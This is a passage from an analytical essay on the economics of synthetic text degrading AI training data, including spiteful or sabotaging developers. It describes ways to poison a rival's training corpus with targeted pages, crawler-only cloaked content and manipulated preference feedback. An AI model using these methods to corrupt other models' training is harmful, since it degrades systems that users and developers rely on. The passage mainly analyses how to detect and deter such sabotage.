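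In the model, the quality of a clue, or of the whole record, is measured by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error. The AI weights its sources by precision, so if its own clue has precision *g* and the record has precision *R*, the clue gets a weight of *g* / (*g* + *R*). In the main version of the model, a person never looks at the record and gives the fresh clue a weight of 1. A person's action therefore reveals what that person found out, while the AI's action mostly repeats what was already in the record and adds less to it as the record improves.

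The paper sets the precision of a human clue at 100 and that of an AI clue at 8, which it describes as AI producing new information at 8% of human quality. The gap in what each adds to the record is even wider, because the information an action adds is proportional to the square of the weight on the fresh clue. Working through the paper's equations gives the record a long-run precision of about 56. The AI therefore puts a weight of 8/64, or one-eighth, on its own clue, and its action adds only 1/64 (about 1.6%) as much new information as a person's. Even if the AI's clues were as good as human ones, its actions would add only about two-fifths as much as a person's.

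The paper then simulates a sudden fall in the price of AI. Almost every firm switches to it. Because few people are still producing fresh clues, the precision of the record drops from about 94 to the mid-50s, the AI's guesses get worse, and some firms go back to human labour. AI's share of production settles at about 70% according to the paper's introduction, or 75% in its results.

The paper's term for this, "data corruption", is misleading, because the AI in the model can tell which entries came from people and which from AI, and it weights them correctly. AI-made entries add very little, but they never mislead it. All the harm comes from human work that no longer happens, so deleting every AI-made entry would help nobody. The model describes the disappearing forum answers on Stack Overflow much better than a web full of bad pages.

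### How much depends on the 8%

The paper infers the 8% from early model-collapse experiments on image models. These experiments used the Fréchet inception distance, a score that compares a set of generated images with real ones and is higher when the match is worse. The paper puts its simulated AI through a similar retraining loop and picks the precision that makes the AI's score worsen as much as in a real experiment. It cites three experiments, in which the score rose by about 300%, 400% and 700%, and uses the smallest rise.

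The mildest number comes from *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, in which Bohacek and Farid (2023) retrained one image model, Stable Diffusion, five times on sets of 900 faces. The paper therefore applies a number from a single model's portraits to generative AI as a whole, including text. The loop also discards the human data, which is the unrealistic set-up discussed earlier.

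More seriously, the experiment doesn't fit the theory. Bohacek and Farid also tried mixtures of real and generated faces, and the image model produced badly distorted faces by the fifth round even when only 3.3% of the training images were generated. In the economic model, a 3.3% share of AI-made data would lower the long-run precision of the record by less than 2%, because the other 96.7% would still bring in new information. Something other than a shortage of new information probably ruined the faces, so we can't use the damage to estimate how much new information AI provides.

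There are also smaller reasons for doubt. The main version of the model has no news that everyone can see, and when an appendix adds a little, the 8% has to become 1% to match the same experiment. The paper's plot of the score also stops at 300% of the starting value, an increase of 200%, so the simulation may have used the wrong target. The paper does acknowledge that the calibration applies best to images, and that newer reasoning models may produce more new information than the calibration implies.

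The return to human labour depends heavily on the 8% figure. When the paper gives AI clues the same precision as human ones, AI's share stays close to 100%. In the main version, though, more AI use makes the record worse whatever the figure, because the AI always gives some weight to the record and people give it none. In the version with public news, AI use improves the record only if AI clues are more than fifty times as precise as human ones.

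The direction of the effect therefore comes from an assumption about people. In another appendix, people can see part of the record, and the result still holds as long as the AI sees more of it and doesn't have much better clues than they do. That seems reasonable for a shopkeeper who knows her own customers. It is less obvious for someone who writes web articles by summarising other web articles, whose work may add little more than a chatbot's.

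### Why the policy depends on who sells the AI

With many competing sellers, the price of AI in this model equals the cost of providing it. Each firm does what is best for itself this year and ignores its tiny effect on the record. A planner who counted everyone's gains would accept a little less AI now for a better record later, so the paper recommends a tax on using AI. The five-developer model has the same gap, but here there are so many decision-makers that each one bears almost none of the damage.

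A monopolist charges more than cost, so fewer firms buy AI and more human work continues. If the monopolist plans ahead, it has a second reason to charge more, because a better record will give it a better product to sell in later years. This second reason corresponds to setting *n* = 1 in the five-developer model, where the developer bears all the damage itself. In the simulations, the two reasons together push AI use below the level the planner would choose, so the planner subsidises AI. The subsidy starts at about 11% of the price and falls to about 3%.

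The case for a tax under competition is more secure than the case for a subsidy under monopoly. The first is a theorem that holds whenever AI use makes the record worse, while the second comes from simulations with one set of numbers, including the doubtful 8%. If AI provides more new information than that, it does less damage, so the right tax would be smaller and a monopolist's high price would presumably be even harder to justify.

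The paper's summary says that "a concentrated AI industry" makes a subsidy optimal, but the analysis finds this only for a single seller that plans ahead. The paper also simulates three sellers that look only at this year's profit, and concludes that AI should still be taxed. The three-seller case is closer to today's market, where several companies compete to sell the leading models, though real companies do plan ahead. The paper doesn't analyze several sellers that plan ahead. In the five-developer model, each such seller would take a fifth of the damage into account, which suggests that some case for a tax would remain unless their prices were already well above cost.

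The paper also considers limiting how much of the old record the AI may read, which would force it to rely more on its own clues and so add more that is new. This seems unlikely to work for language models, which get most of their ability from old text. The paper finds that if the AI's clues get worse when it has less to read, the limit can make the record worse.

### A subsidy formula with the wrong sign

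*The Economics of Model Collapse* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov, 2026), a preprint that only sketches its proofs, gives an exact formula for the best subsidy on human-made data. The formula looks more useful to an official, but it doesn't hold up.

The formula is

*s* = KL / (2κ).

KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far model-generated text has drifted from human text, and κ (kappa) is the harm per unit of drift, so the total harm is κ × KL. The subsidy formula divides by κ, so the subsidy shrinks as the harm per unit of drift grows. With a drift of 0.34 and the preprint's own value of 0.85 for κ, the subsidy is 0.2. If the same drift did twice as much harm, the subsidy would fall to 0.1. In the five-developer model, by contrast, doubling *d* doubles the damage to others and strengthens the case for correcting it.

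The formula also doesn't follow from the conditions stated for it. The preprint assumes that a small increase in the subsidy reduces the harm at a rate of κ × KL / (2*s*). The best subsidy is the one at which this reduction equals the extra cost of paying more. If the extra cost is a constant *c*, then *s* = κ × KL / (2*c*), which rises with κ as one would expect. (This leaves out a second term, for buyers who can't tell what kind of data they are getting, which the preprint includes in its derivation but drops from the result without explanation.) The printed formula would require the extra cost to equal κ² plus that second term, and the preprint gives no reason why it should. The starting assumption is also strange, because it makes the harm infinite when there is no subsidy.

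A related formula gives the best strength for a watermark, a statistical signal that a developer adds to a model's output so that others can detect it later. According to the text, this strength equals the subsidy when detection is perfect, but the formula gives zero in that case.

The preprint also reports experiments in which the subsidy cuts the synthetic share of the data from 41% to 22%. Each generation of training took about nine hours on eight processors, or 72 processor-hours, so comparing four market designs over ten generations would take about 2,880. The preprint reports 1,120 for the whole project. There may be an innocent explanation, such as shared runs. Until someone publishes full proofs and repeats the experiments, neither the formula nor the 22% is a sound basis for setting a subsidy. Paying for human writing may still be a good idea, since the argument for it doesn't depend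 on this preprint.

### When there is little to correct

All of this assumes that *d* is large enough to matter. If *d* is close to zero, the gap is too, and developers can release as much as they like without hurting one another.

One way to get there is cheap filtering. A developer will remove a unit of synthetic text if it can do so reliably for less than the harm the text would do, so *d* can't be larger than the cost of filtering. Suppose that cost is 0.1 per unit. Each of the five developers then releases 9.9 when 9.5 would be best, and each loses 0.08, compared with 8 before. The loss falls by a factor of 100 when the damage per unit falls by a factor of 10, because it depends on the square of the gap between the actual release and the best one. With a loss this small, almost any tax would cost more to run than it could save.

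Filtering doesn't work very well yet, as far as anyone outside the large companies can tell. The detectors described earlier make enough errors that some of the harm remains after a developer pays for filtering. Myakala and colleagues point out that some other methods need examples already labelled as synthetic, or access to the model that wrote the text. A small developer may have neither. Each developer also has to pay separately to remove the same page, so a filter that looks cheap to one company costs the industry several times as much.

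The other way is for synthetic text to be useful. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises earlier research in which adding such text carelessly can cause collapse, but selecting it carefully can prevent this and even produce a better model. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) is about having models rewrite web pages as training material. The clearest success is outside language, where Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely from games against itself. If synthetic web text helped in the same way, *d* would be negative. At *d* = −1, each developer would release 11 units when 15 would be best for the group, and the right policy would be to subsidise releasing more.

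But the result of every game shows whether a Go program won, whereas the roofer's page has had no such check. Good synthetic text can help a model, but that doesn't show that the synthetic text on the public web does.

Cheap filters and better synthetic text would not necessarily keep people writing, and in *Generative AI and Data Quality* all of the harm comes from people ceasing to write. But harm is possible even if they continue. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes a "curse of precision", in which a good model leads writers to rely on it more, their work becomes more alike, and the next model learns from that work. In this theory, a model can get worse even if its developer keeps buying new work from human writers and filters out every page a chatbot wrote, because the writers' own work is less varied than it used to be.

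## What follows if the aim is to harm rivals

The developers in the last section ignore how their rivals do. Suppose one of them instead counts a rival's loss as a gain for itself. We can add this to the five-developer model with one new term, so that the developer maximizes its own earnings minus α (alpha) times the average payoff of its rivals. When α = 0, it is self-interested, as before. When α = 1, it cares only about its relative payoff and doesn't mind losing a dollar if each of its rivals loses a dollar too.

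### How much a hostile developer releases

The damage also has to be split in two, because a developer may suffer less from its own text than its rivals do. Let a unit of text cost the developer that releases it *s* and each rival *r*. (Both were equal to *d* before.) One more unit brings the developer *a* − *x* in benefit and costs it *s*. It also lowers the rivals' average payoff by *r*, which a hostile developer values at α*r*. The developer stops when these add up to zero, which happens at

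*x* = *a* − *s* + α*r*.

Keep *a* = 10 and *r* = 1, and let a shielded emitter have *s* = 0.2.

| Developer | α | *s* | Volume released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Careless, ignores all damage | 0 | 1, but ignored | 10 |
| Cares only about relative payoff | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Self-interested and shielded | 0 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| Cares only about relative payoff and shielded | 1 | 0.2 | 10.8 |

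Without a shield, the hostile developer releases exactly as much as the careless one. Each unit lowers the developer's payoff and its average rival's by the same amount, so the damage cancels out when one payoff is subtracted from the other. A developer that cares only about the difference therefore behaves as if there were no damage. An outsider can't infer the motive from the volume released or from earnings. Next to four self-interested developers that each release 9 units, the careless developer and the hostile one would both earn 4 while the others earn 3.5.

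With a shield, however, the hostile developer releases 10.8 units, and every unit after the tenth lowers its benefit, even leaving aside the damage. Neither carelessness nor self-interest would take it that far. But an outsider would have to know *a* quite accurately to conclude this. If *a* were really 11, a shielded developer with no interest in its rivals would also release 10.8.

Now suppose all five developers are shielded from their own text but not from one another's. When all are self-interested, each releases 9.8 and earns 8.82. If one turns hostile and releases 10.8, its earnings fall to 8.32 and those of the other four fall to 7.82. It gives up 0.5 of its own earnings to be 0.5 ahead of the others. This is spite by the definitions in section 1, unless the developer expects its lead to bring in more than 0.5 later. If all five release 10.8, each earns 4.32 and nobody is ahead.

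Mild hostility barely reduces a developer's own earnings. A shielded developer with α = 0.1 releases 9.9 instead of 9.8, which loses it 0.005 and loses each rival 0.1, twenty times as much. Near the volume that maximizes a developer's earnings, a small increase hardly changes those earnings, while the harm to others grows linearly. So a company with a slight preference for hurting its competitors could act on it for years without a noticeable effect on its accounts.

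Unlike the self-interested developer, the hostile one reacts to how vulnerable its rivals are. If all its rivals got perfect filters, *r* would be zero and the shielded hostile developer's figure would drop from 10.8 to 9.8, while the self-interested developer's would not change.

### Where such a preference could come from

Companies that lose money to hurt others should tend to go out of business, so it isn't obvious why any would do it. Biologists have the same puzzle about spite in animals, and W. D. Hamilton proposed an answer in 1970. *Developments in the theory of social evolution* (Gardner, 2004) gives the condition for a behaviour to evolve as *RB* > *C*, where *C* is the fitness the actor loses, *B* is the fitness the recipient gains, and *R* is how closely the two are related. Spite harms the recipient, so *B* is negative and the condition can hold only if *R* is negative too.

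Negative relatedness means that the victim is less similar to the attacker than the other competitors are. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* gives the formula *R* = (*Q*₁ − *Q*₂) / (1 − *Q*₂). *Q*₁ is the chance that the attacker and victim share a gene, and *Q*₂ is the chance that the attacker shares one with a competitor that it leaves alone and that benefits when the victim is weakened. If *Q*₁ is 0.2 and *Q*₂ is 0.5, then *R* is −0.6, and selection would favour inflicting a harm of 10 if the attacker loses less than 6 by doing so.

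If the attacker harms everyone alike, *Q*₁ equals *Q*₂ and *R* is zero, so the harm is not worth any loss to the attacker. The paper concludes that indiscriminate spite cannot evolve. Animals in a small population that harm their neighbours indiscriminately do so because they benefit from the weaker competition, which makes the behaviour selfish rather than spiteful. Filling the public web with bad text is almost completely indiscriminate. A company has no genes, and the nearest thing to a relative would be a firm it partly owns, which trains on the same web and is harmed too. Hamilton's argument therefore does not support the idea of a purely spiteful polluter.

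Another part of the biology applies a little better to AI developers. Gardner and West argued in *Spite and the scale of competition* (2004) that spite evolves more easily when competition is local, meaning that individuals compete mainly with those around them rather than with the whole population. They also argued that local competition was often an unstated assumption in earlier models that produced spite. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested the idea on bacteria in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas Aeruginosa* and found that spiteful strains did better under local than global competition. A handful of developers competing for the same customers looks more like local competition, though this is only an analogy.

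The argument in Schaffer (1988), *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, doesn't depend on the players being related. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once everyone has adopted it, no newcomer can beat by behaving differently. Schaffer showed that in a finite population, a player using such a strategy acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs, and that it does more to lower theirs when the population is smaller. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, explain that Schaffer's stable strategy is the one players would choose if they cared only about the difference between their payoffs (α = 1). They add that players who imitate whoever is doing best often end up using it too.

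The five unshielded developers show how imitation does this. All of them start at 9 and earn 4.5. One moves to 10, perhaps because its managers don't know about the effect on training data. It now earns 4 and the others earn 3.5, so a second developer copies it because it earns the most. Those two then earn 3 and the remaining three earn 2.5. Each further copy lowers the copier's earnings by 0.5 and everyone else's by 1, but developers at 10 always earn 0.5 more than those at 9. Imitation continues until all five are at 10 and earn nothing. It stops there because a developer that tried 11 would earn 0.5 less than the rest, so nobody would copy it.

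Nobody in this example wants to hurt anyone, but the companies all behave as if they did. This is harm in the sense of function, which section 1 counts as a side effect. Schaffer's result can therefore explain why hostile-looking behaviour would spread among a few developers, but it isn't evidence that any of them intended harm.

A more ordinary source is a market where the winner takes most of the money. If nearly all customers choose the best model, or investors fund only the leader, a developer can profit from a better rank even if its own model is no better. Suppose the leader will probably get a contract worth 20. The shielded developer that gave up 0.5 for a small lead recovers that loss on average if the lead raises its chance of winning the contract by 2.5 percentage points. It then cares about relative payoff only because a lead is profitable, so its attack is sabotage rather than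 spite.

### When harming rivals pays straight away

Harming a competitor can also be profitable when firms aren't competing for first place. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until smaller ones give up, then raises its prices. Because the large firm sells more, it loses money faster than they do. Raising rivals' costs avoids this problem because a competitor with higher costs quickly produces less, which lets the attacker raise its price or gain customers even if the competitor never leaves the market.

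One of their examples is the Klor's case, in which the retailer Broadway-Hale may have persuaded suppliers not to sell to a competing shop. If those were the most efficient suppliers, the boycott would have raised the shop's costs. Another is a compulsory product standard that costs the dominant firm almost nothing but shuts out other firms.

Salop and Scheffman also derive a condition for a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose an action raises the small firms' cost of producing one more unit by *M* and the dominant firm's average cost by *A*. The action is sure to pay if

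*M* / (1 + *e* / ((1 − *k*) × *f*)) > *A*.

The left-hand side is how much the market price rises if the dominant firm keeps its output the same. The dominant firm's market share is *k*. When the price rises by 1%, customers cut their purchases by *e*% and the small firms increase their output by *f*%. With *k* = 0.5, *e* = 1 and *f* = 2, the price rises by half of *M*. So an action that adds 4 to the small firms' costs and 0.5 to the dominant firm's raises the price by 2, and the dominant firm makes 1.5 more on every unit.

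Pollution fits this condition rather badly. A developer cleans its corpus once per model, so cleaning doesn't change the cost of answering one more question, which is the cost used in the formula. The more plausible route, which Salop and Scheffman mention separately, is that higher average costs can drive out some small firms and keep others from entering. Good detection is expensive, so small developers might well be the ones driven out. A developer could also raise its rivals' costs without publishing any bad pages, by buying exclusive rights to large archives of human writing.

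The five-developer model has so far left out customers who switch. Suppose the shielded developer gains, as new business, a quarter of what its rivals lose from its extra unit. The unit costs it 0.5 and costs the four rivals 4 in total, so it gets 1 back and ends up 0.5 richer instead of 0.5 poorer. It would break even if it captured an eighth. With a quarter, its best volume is again 10.8, the same as for the developer that simply wants its rivals to suffer, so a developer that sabotages rivals for profit can also look the same as one that does it out of spite.

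This complicates the table in section 1, where the saboteur loses money at first and recovers it later. If a developer recovers the money within the same quarter, its accounts may never show a loss, so the absence of a loss doesn't rule out sabotage.

### The number of competitors

Bad text on the public web reaches every rival, but a developer could also go after a single one. The trouble with this is that the other rivals benefit as well. If there are *n* developers in all, and one of them spends *c* to do *h* of harm to another, the attacker's own payoff falls by *c* and the average payoff of its rivals falls by *h* / (*n* − 1). Its relative payoff therefore changes by

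*h* / (*n* − 1) − *c*.

A bystander spends nothing, and both the attacker and the victim are among its rivals, so its relative payoff rises by (*h* + *c*) / (*n* − 1). With *h* = 10 and *c* = 2:

| Developers in all | Change for the attacker | Change for each bystander |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +8 | No bystanders |
| 3 | +3 | +6 |
| 5 | +0.5 | +3 |
| 6 | 0 | +2.4 |
| 11 | −1 | +1.2 |

The attack improves the attacker's standing only if there are fewer than six competitors. Even with five, each bystander gains six times as much as the attacker, so every developer would much rather someone else carried out the attack. Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, reached the same conclusion about lobbying and for this reason called sabotage a "small number" phenomenon.

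This comfort has two limits. A crowded market discourages attacks on one company but not pollution that hits them all, because bad text that lowers every rival's payoff by *r* lowers their average by *r*, however many rivals there are. Having more rivals does mean that more companies might notice the pollution. The formula also applies only if the attacker compares itself with the average. In a winner-take-most market, the developer in second place cares mainly about the one in first, and may not mind helping the others if they are far behind. *Sabotage in contests*, a survey of the economics literature, notes that most sabotage targets the most able contestant.

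### Why relative payoff leaves nothing to bargain over

Two self-interested developers can both gain by agreeing to release less, though they may have trouble trusting each other. In the model with *n* = 2 and no shields, each releases 9 and earns 31.5 without an agreement. If both cut back to 8, each earns 32.

If two developers each care only about relative payoff, meaning their own earnings minus the other's, any gain for one is an equal loss for the other, because their relative payoffs always add up to zero. Duersch and colleagues prove that this holds for every symmetric two-player game, whatever the original payoffs.

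In the example, the two hostile developers each release 10 and earn 30. Cutting back to 8 would earn each of them 2 more, but neither would care, because the difference between them would still be zero. If they agreed to cut back and only one did, it would fall 2 behind.

Rock-paper-scissors has no stable pair of moves, because every move loses to another. Duersch and colleagues show that a symmetric two-player zero-sum game has a stable pair unless every move can be beaten in this way. The release game has one, at 10 each, because a developer's best volume doesn't depend on what its rival releases.

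The relative payoffs of all five developers also add up to zero, so no agreement can improve the standing of all five. However, four of them could gain by combining against the fifth. In this model, hostile developers can therefore cooperate as long as there is someone outside their group to harm.

The result holds exactly only at α = 1. A developer with α = 0.9 still values a tenth of any gain that it and its rivals share equally, and two such developers would both prefer the deal at 8. Real companies have wages to pay and presumably care about money for its own sake, so it would be strange for one to be completely indifferent to a mutually profitable deal. A hostile developer would more likely accept a deal but demand better terms than a self-interested one would.

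### What it would cost to do the harm

So far, the hostile developer has only released more of the same text. It could also try to make the text worse and let its customers spread it. The shielded developer at 9.8 units gets a benefit of about 50 from its product. If worse output reduced that benefit by 5%, or 2.5, the developer would have to do 2.5 of extra damage to each rival to avoid losing ground to them. Over 9.8 units, it would have to raise *r* from 1 to about 1.26 without raising *s*. This is a poor strategy in practice too, because customers see every bad answer, while crawlers find only the published ones.

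Bad output isn't good evidence of hostility, because developers may accept it in exchange for higher benchmark scores. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) trained a set of French and English models, then continued training them on data that included the test questions from standard benchmarks. The models' scores rose to a competitive level, while the quality of their writing fell moderately. A company desperate to rank well could do the same and spread slightly worse text across the web without considering its rivals' training data.

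A developer that publishes text directly avoids harming its own customers, but doing this in bulk would be almost pointless. To raise the synthetic share of a two-billion-page crawl by one percentage point, a saboteur would have to get about 20 million synthetic pages into it. At the growth rate Visokay and colleagues estimate, other people's publishing raises the share by that much in about six weeks.

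A sensible saboteur would pick a narrow subject instead. In the earlier example of the clock technique, only two documents out of 20,000 described it, so three wrong ones would outnumber them. Godey and colleagues note that any model trained on web text is potentially open to this sort of poisoning. They put three harmless kinds into their own training data for other researchers to study, including invented facts and sequences of text that make the model switch languages. This shows that a developer can poison its own corpus, but poisoning somebody else's is much harder, because the pages would have to be crawled and then get past the filters. Godey and colleagues' own quality filter, for example, gave its top rating to only about 40% of the English web text that remained after near-duplicates were removed. The saboteur would also need a private list of its planted pages to keep them out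 of its own corpus, and would have to hope that nobody found the list.

Decoys are targeted even more narrowly. If a developer suspects a customer of copying its model by training on large numbers of its answers, it can send that customer false or useless material. The decoy tools in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, are an example. The main risk is suspecting the wrong people. If 100 of 10,000 customers are copying, and a test catches 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, the developer would send decoys to 90 copiers and 198 honest customers. One can also fairly argue that decoys are self-defence rather than an attack, since a copier can avoid the harm by not copying. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how much damage decoys or deliberately worsened output would do to a rival's model.

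### Manipulated feedback on a rival's platform

There are experiments on one channel, user preference data. Many platforms show a user several outputs, record which one the user prefers, and use the choices to train the next model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) examines what happens if a competitor hires people to choose badly on purpose.

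In Wei and Zhang's theory, the effect of the hired users depends on how their choices relate to those of real users. Suppose half of a model's pictures are of a kind that real users prefer slightly, by odds of 1.2 to 1. With honest feedback, the share of these pictures in the next model rises from 50% to about 55%. If a fifth of the users are hired and always pick the other kind, it falls to 44%. If real users' preference were 2 to 1, the share would still rise to 53% despite the attack. A minority that always picks the same kind can therefore outvote a majority with a slight preference, but not so easily one with a strong preference. More generally, Wei and Zhang prove that the model keeps improving as long as the false choices are positively correlated with the genuine ones. If the correlation is negative, there is no such guarantee.

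The experiment used an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. Simulated users scored each picture by its category, from 10 for an airplane and 9 for a car down to 1 for a truck. In each round the model made 50,000 pictures, and a program that had learned the users' preferences selected 25,000 of them for training the next version. The attacker had its own customers compare pictures from the rival's model to learn what people liked. It then reversed 20% of these preferences, choosing the ones whose reversal it calculated would do the most damage.

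After one round, the average score was 6.36 with honest feedback and between 5.47 and 5.65 under attack, depending on the method. A model that made equal numbers of all ten categories would score 5.5, so one round of the attack cancelled nearly all of the improvement. The score kept falling over further rounds, until the model mostly made the categories that users liked least. Reversing 20% of the preferences at random did less harm and gave erratic results.

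The paper describes its simpler ways of choosing which preferences to reverse as weaker than the mathematically demanding ones. The one-round scores don't support this. The simple methods lowered the average score to 5.56 and 5.60, and two versions of the demanding method lowered it to 5.60 and 5.65. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Mixing real pictures into the training data, the usual protection against model collapse, didn't help much. It pulled the model back towards the real mixture of categories, but not towards what users wanted. The platform could also throw out feedback that looks abnormal, but Wei and Zhang point out that this may silence real users with minority tastes, and they designed the attack to keep the false preferences close to normal ones.

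These results fall well short of showing that one chatbot company could ruin another's product. Wei and Zhang mention ChatGPT and Claude as examples of competitors, but they only tested image models. They also assumed that both companies' users have the same tastes and that the attacker knows how much of its false feedback will get through. The attack made the model produce pictures of the wrong things, which is bad for business, but the quality of the pictures didn't drop noticeably. It also doesn't affect the shared training data, at least until someone publishes the pictures, so it harms only one rival, and other competitors benefit along with the attacker.

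Wei and Zhang don't estimate what the attack would cost. Suppose the rival collects a million honest comparisons for each new model. For false comparisons to make up 20% of the total, the attacker has to add 250,000 of them. At 30 seconds each, that is about 2,100 hours of work, or a little over a year for one person. A large company could easily pay for that. It would probably find it harder to run thousands of accounts that look like ordinary customers and repeat this for every new model, especially since anyone it hired could tell a journalist.

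## Evidence that separates a side effect from sabotage

Suppose a developer's new model gives strange answers about one programming language. Its engineers trace the fault to several thousand web pages and suspect a rival of planting them. They can't tell the rival's motive from how much text it releases, since a careless developer may release as much as a hostile one. They need evidence that is much more common after sabotage than in ordinary business.

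Investigators would do well to start with public evidence, such as the state of the market and the pages themselves. The rival's private records may be more informative, but a court will probably want a good reason before ordering a company to hand them over.

### Would the developer have released the text anyway?

Competition lawyers have a similar problem when a large firm cuts its prices and a smaller one goes bankrupt. The price cut may have been meant to drive the smaller firm out, or the large firm may have been more efficient. According to *Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2019), authorities and courts routinely use a profit-sacrifice test, in which they ask whether the large firm gave up profit because it expected to earn more once its rival had gone.

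The standard definition comes from Ordover and Willig, in *An Economic Definition of Predation* (1981). They call a practice predatory if it would not pay without the rival's exit but does pay with it. Their example has two firms that each drive out a rival:

| Profit | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| From what it did, with the rival gone | 110 | 110 |
| From what it did, if the rival had stayed viable | 100 | 100 |
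| From the alternative, with the rival still viable | 105 | 95 |

Both firms end up with 110 and both rivals close. Firm A's conduct was predatory because, if its rival had been able to survive, Firm A would have earned 5 more by doing something else. Firm B would have acted as it did even if its rival had been able to survive.

Ordover and Willig would make this comparison only after establishing that an attack could be profitable. For that, the market must have few competitors, newcomers must face costs that established firms have already sunk, and a firm that leaves must find it expensive to return. The last condition is doubtful for a polluted corpus, because a developer that still has its staff and computers can delete the bad pages and train again. The attacker would then have only a few months to recover its costs. But the definition covers only conduct that may drive an existing rival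 out, and a polluter could also profit if a rival survives with a worse model. The check also can't rule out spite, because a spiteful developer doesn't expect to recover its costs.

Werden (2006) supports a closely related test, the no-economic-sense test. Conduct fails this test only if it would make no economic sense apart from its tendency to eliminate competition. Under both tests, the harm from a polluted corpus was a side effect if the developer would have released the text even with no rivals training on it.

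In the five-developer model, a shielded emitter does best by releasing 9.8 units, which earns it 48.0, not counting the damage from other developers' text. The hostile one releases 10.8 units and earns 47.5. The extra unit fails both tests because it reduces the emitter's earnings by 0.5 and makes sense only as a way to hurt rivals.

The answer changes if one tests all 10.8 units together. They still earn 47.5, so they pass the lenient version of the no-economic-sense test, under which any profit that doesn't come from harming competition is enough. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, which the department withdrew in May 2009, objects that conduct could pass this version with only $1 of such profit and still do tremendous harm. An investigator should therefore test the suspicious pages separately from the chatbot business.

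The tests can also lead an investigator to condemn a company that only made a mistake. An unshielded developer that doesn't know about the damage releases 10 units when 9 would be best for it, and it loses 0.5, the same amount the hostile developer gave up. Ordover and Willig assume that businesses know how their actions affect their profits, which is hard to assume here because nobody has measured the damage. The investigator therefore has to ask what the developer, given what it believed at the time, would have done if no rival had trained on its output. The careless developer would still have released 10 units.

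Nobody can observe a world in which rivals don't train on the text, but real events sometimes come close. Suppose every rival starts using a filter that removes the suspect's text. A self-interested developer would keep its output the same, while the hostile one in the model would cut its output from 10.8 units to 9.8. A fall in demand could cause the same drop, but it should also reduce the suspect's output in places that crawlers can't reach, such as business software, so the investigator could check there.

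### Objections from competition law

The best-known objection to these tests matters less here than in court. Salop (2006), in *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard*, argues that they should measure harm to consumers instead of the firm's profits. In one of his examples, a dominant firm spends $3 per unit on an improvement worth $5 to users. The new design doesn't work with competitors' products, so the firm can raise its price by $50. The firm passes the test because the improvement pays for itself, but its customers are much worse off. This is a strong argument against using the test to decide what should be legal, but the question here is whether the harm was a purpose, and Salop accepts that profit sacrifice can be useful evidence of that.

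Another objection is that ordinary investment also gives up money now to earn more later. A developer spends heavily on a model before it has any customers. In *Exclusionary Conduct*, Pate (2005) defends the no-economic-sense test but agrees that a short-term loss alone proves nothing, because a business may have good reasons for it that don't depend on weaker competition. So losing money on a chatbot isn't evidence of sabotage, even if the chatbot fills the web with text.

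Harming a rival may also cost very little. In one case that Salop cites, a tobacco company destroyed the racks in which shops displayed its competitors' products, without a convincing business reason. This presumably cost the company almost nothing. The slightly hostile developer in the last section gave up only 0.005. Whether the act had any benefit besides the harm is therefore more useful evidence than how much the actor gave up.

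It can also be unclear which profits to count. In another of Salop's examples, a dominant firm pays suppliers $500 to stop selling to its closest competitor. It then sells 100 more units, which would bring in $1,000 even at the old price. The firm passes the test if those sales count as legitimate, because the payment was then profitable without any price rise, and fails if they don't. The same problem arises when a polluter wins customers from rivals whose models got worse. In the last section's example, an extra unit cost the developer 0.5 and won it new business worth 1. But those customers would have stayed with the rivals if no rival had trained on the text, so their money doesn't count and the unit fails the test.

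Finally, anyone can think of a more profitable option in hindsight. The U.S. Department of Justice warned that a firm may not have known about its other options, and that no defendant should have to show that it chose the best of every conceivable one. Pate says the no-economic-sense test avoids some of this problem by using only the information the firm had when it acted.

### Why gaining from a rival's loss proves little

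Accusations often begin with the fact that the suspect benefited, but in most markets every competitor did. *Weyerhaeuser and the Search for Antitrust's Holy Grail*, an essay on competition law, points out that a firm with a lower price or a better product also takes business from its rivals and makes it harder for them to survive.

If one of five developers releases a bad model, all four others may pick up its customers, so a company's gain alone doesn't distinguish an attacker from a bystander. The largest gain isn't much of a clue either. In the earlier example of an attack on one of five developers, each bystander's relative payoff improved six times as much as the attacker's. Evidence of planning would be more useful. For instance, the suspect may have hired extra sales staff for the victim's customers before anyone outside knew that the model was faulty, although it could have done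 so because of a guess or a rumour.

### Patterns in the text

Ordinary synthetic text should cover the subjects that businesses and forum users write about, and its volume should grow as more of them use chatbots. A saboteur has more to gain from targeting a narrow subject, so a sudden batch of wrong pages about a rival's strongest product deserves attention. So does text that appears in one company's crawl but not in others from the same month.

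Innocent publishers can produce the same pattern. A site funded by advertising may publish thousands of chatbot-written pages the week a new version of a programming language comes out, because people search for it then. Adverts or product links on the pages would suggest this kind of publisher. A difference between two crawls may only mean that the site blocks one of the crawlers. The test also misses a saboteur who spreads the pages over a year and several subjects.

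Clusters can also appear by chance when an investigator searches many subjects. If each of 20 subjects has a 5% chance of an unusual spike in a given month, the chance of at least one spike is 64%. The investigator should therefore choose the subject before searching, or check a suspected cluster against data not used to find it.

#### Pages for crawlers only

Text that a website gives to crawlers but hides from readers is stronger evidence of sabotage. An investigator can check for it by requesting the same page with an ordinary browser and under a crawler's name, then comparing the two copies. Text that no reader sees earns no advertising revenue and sells nothing, which removes most of the usual reasons to publish it. The comparison therefore helps show whether the text would exist if no model trained on it.

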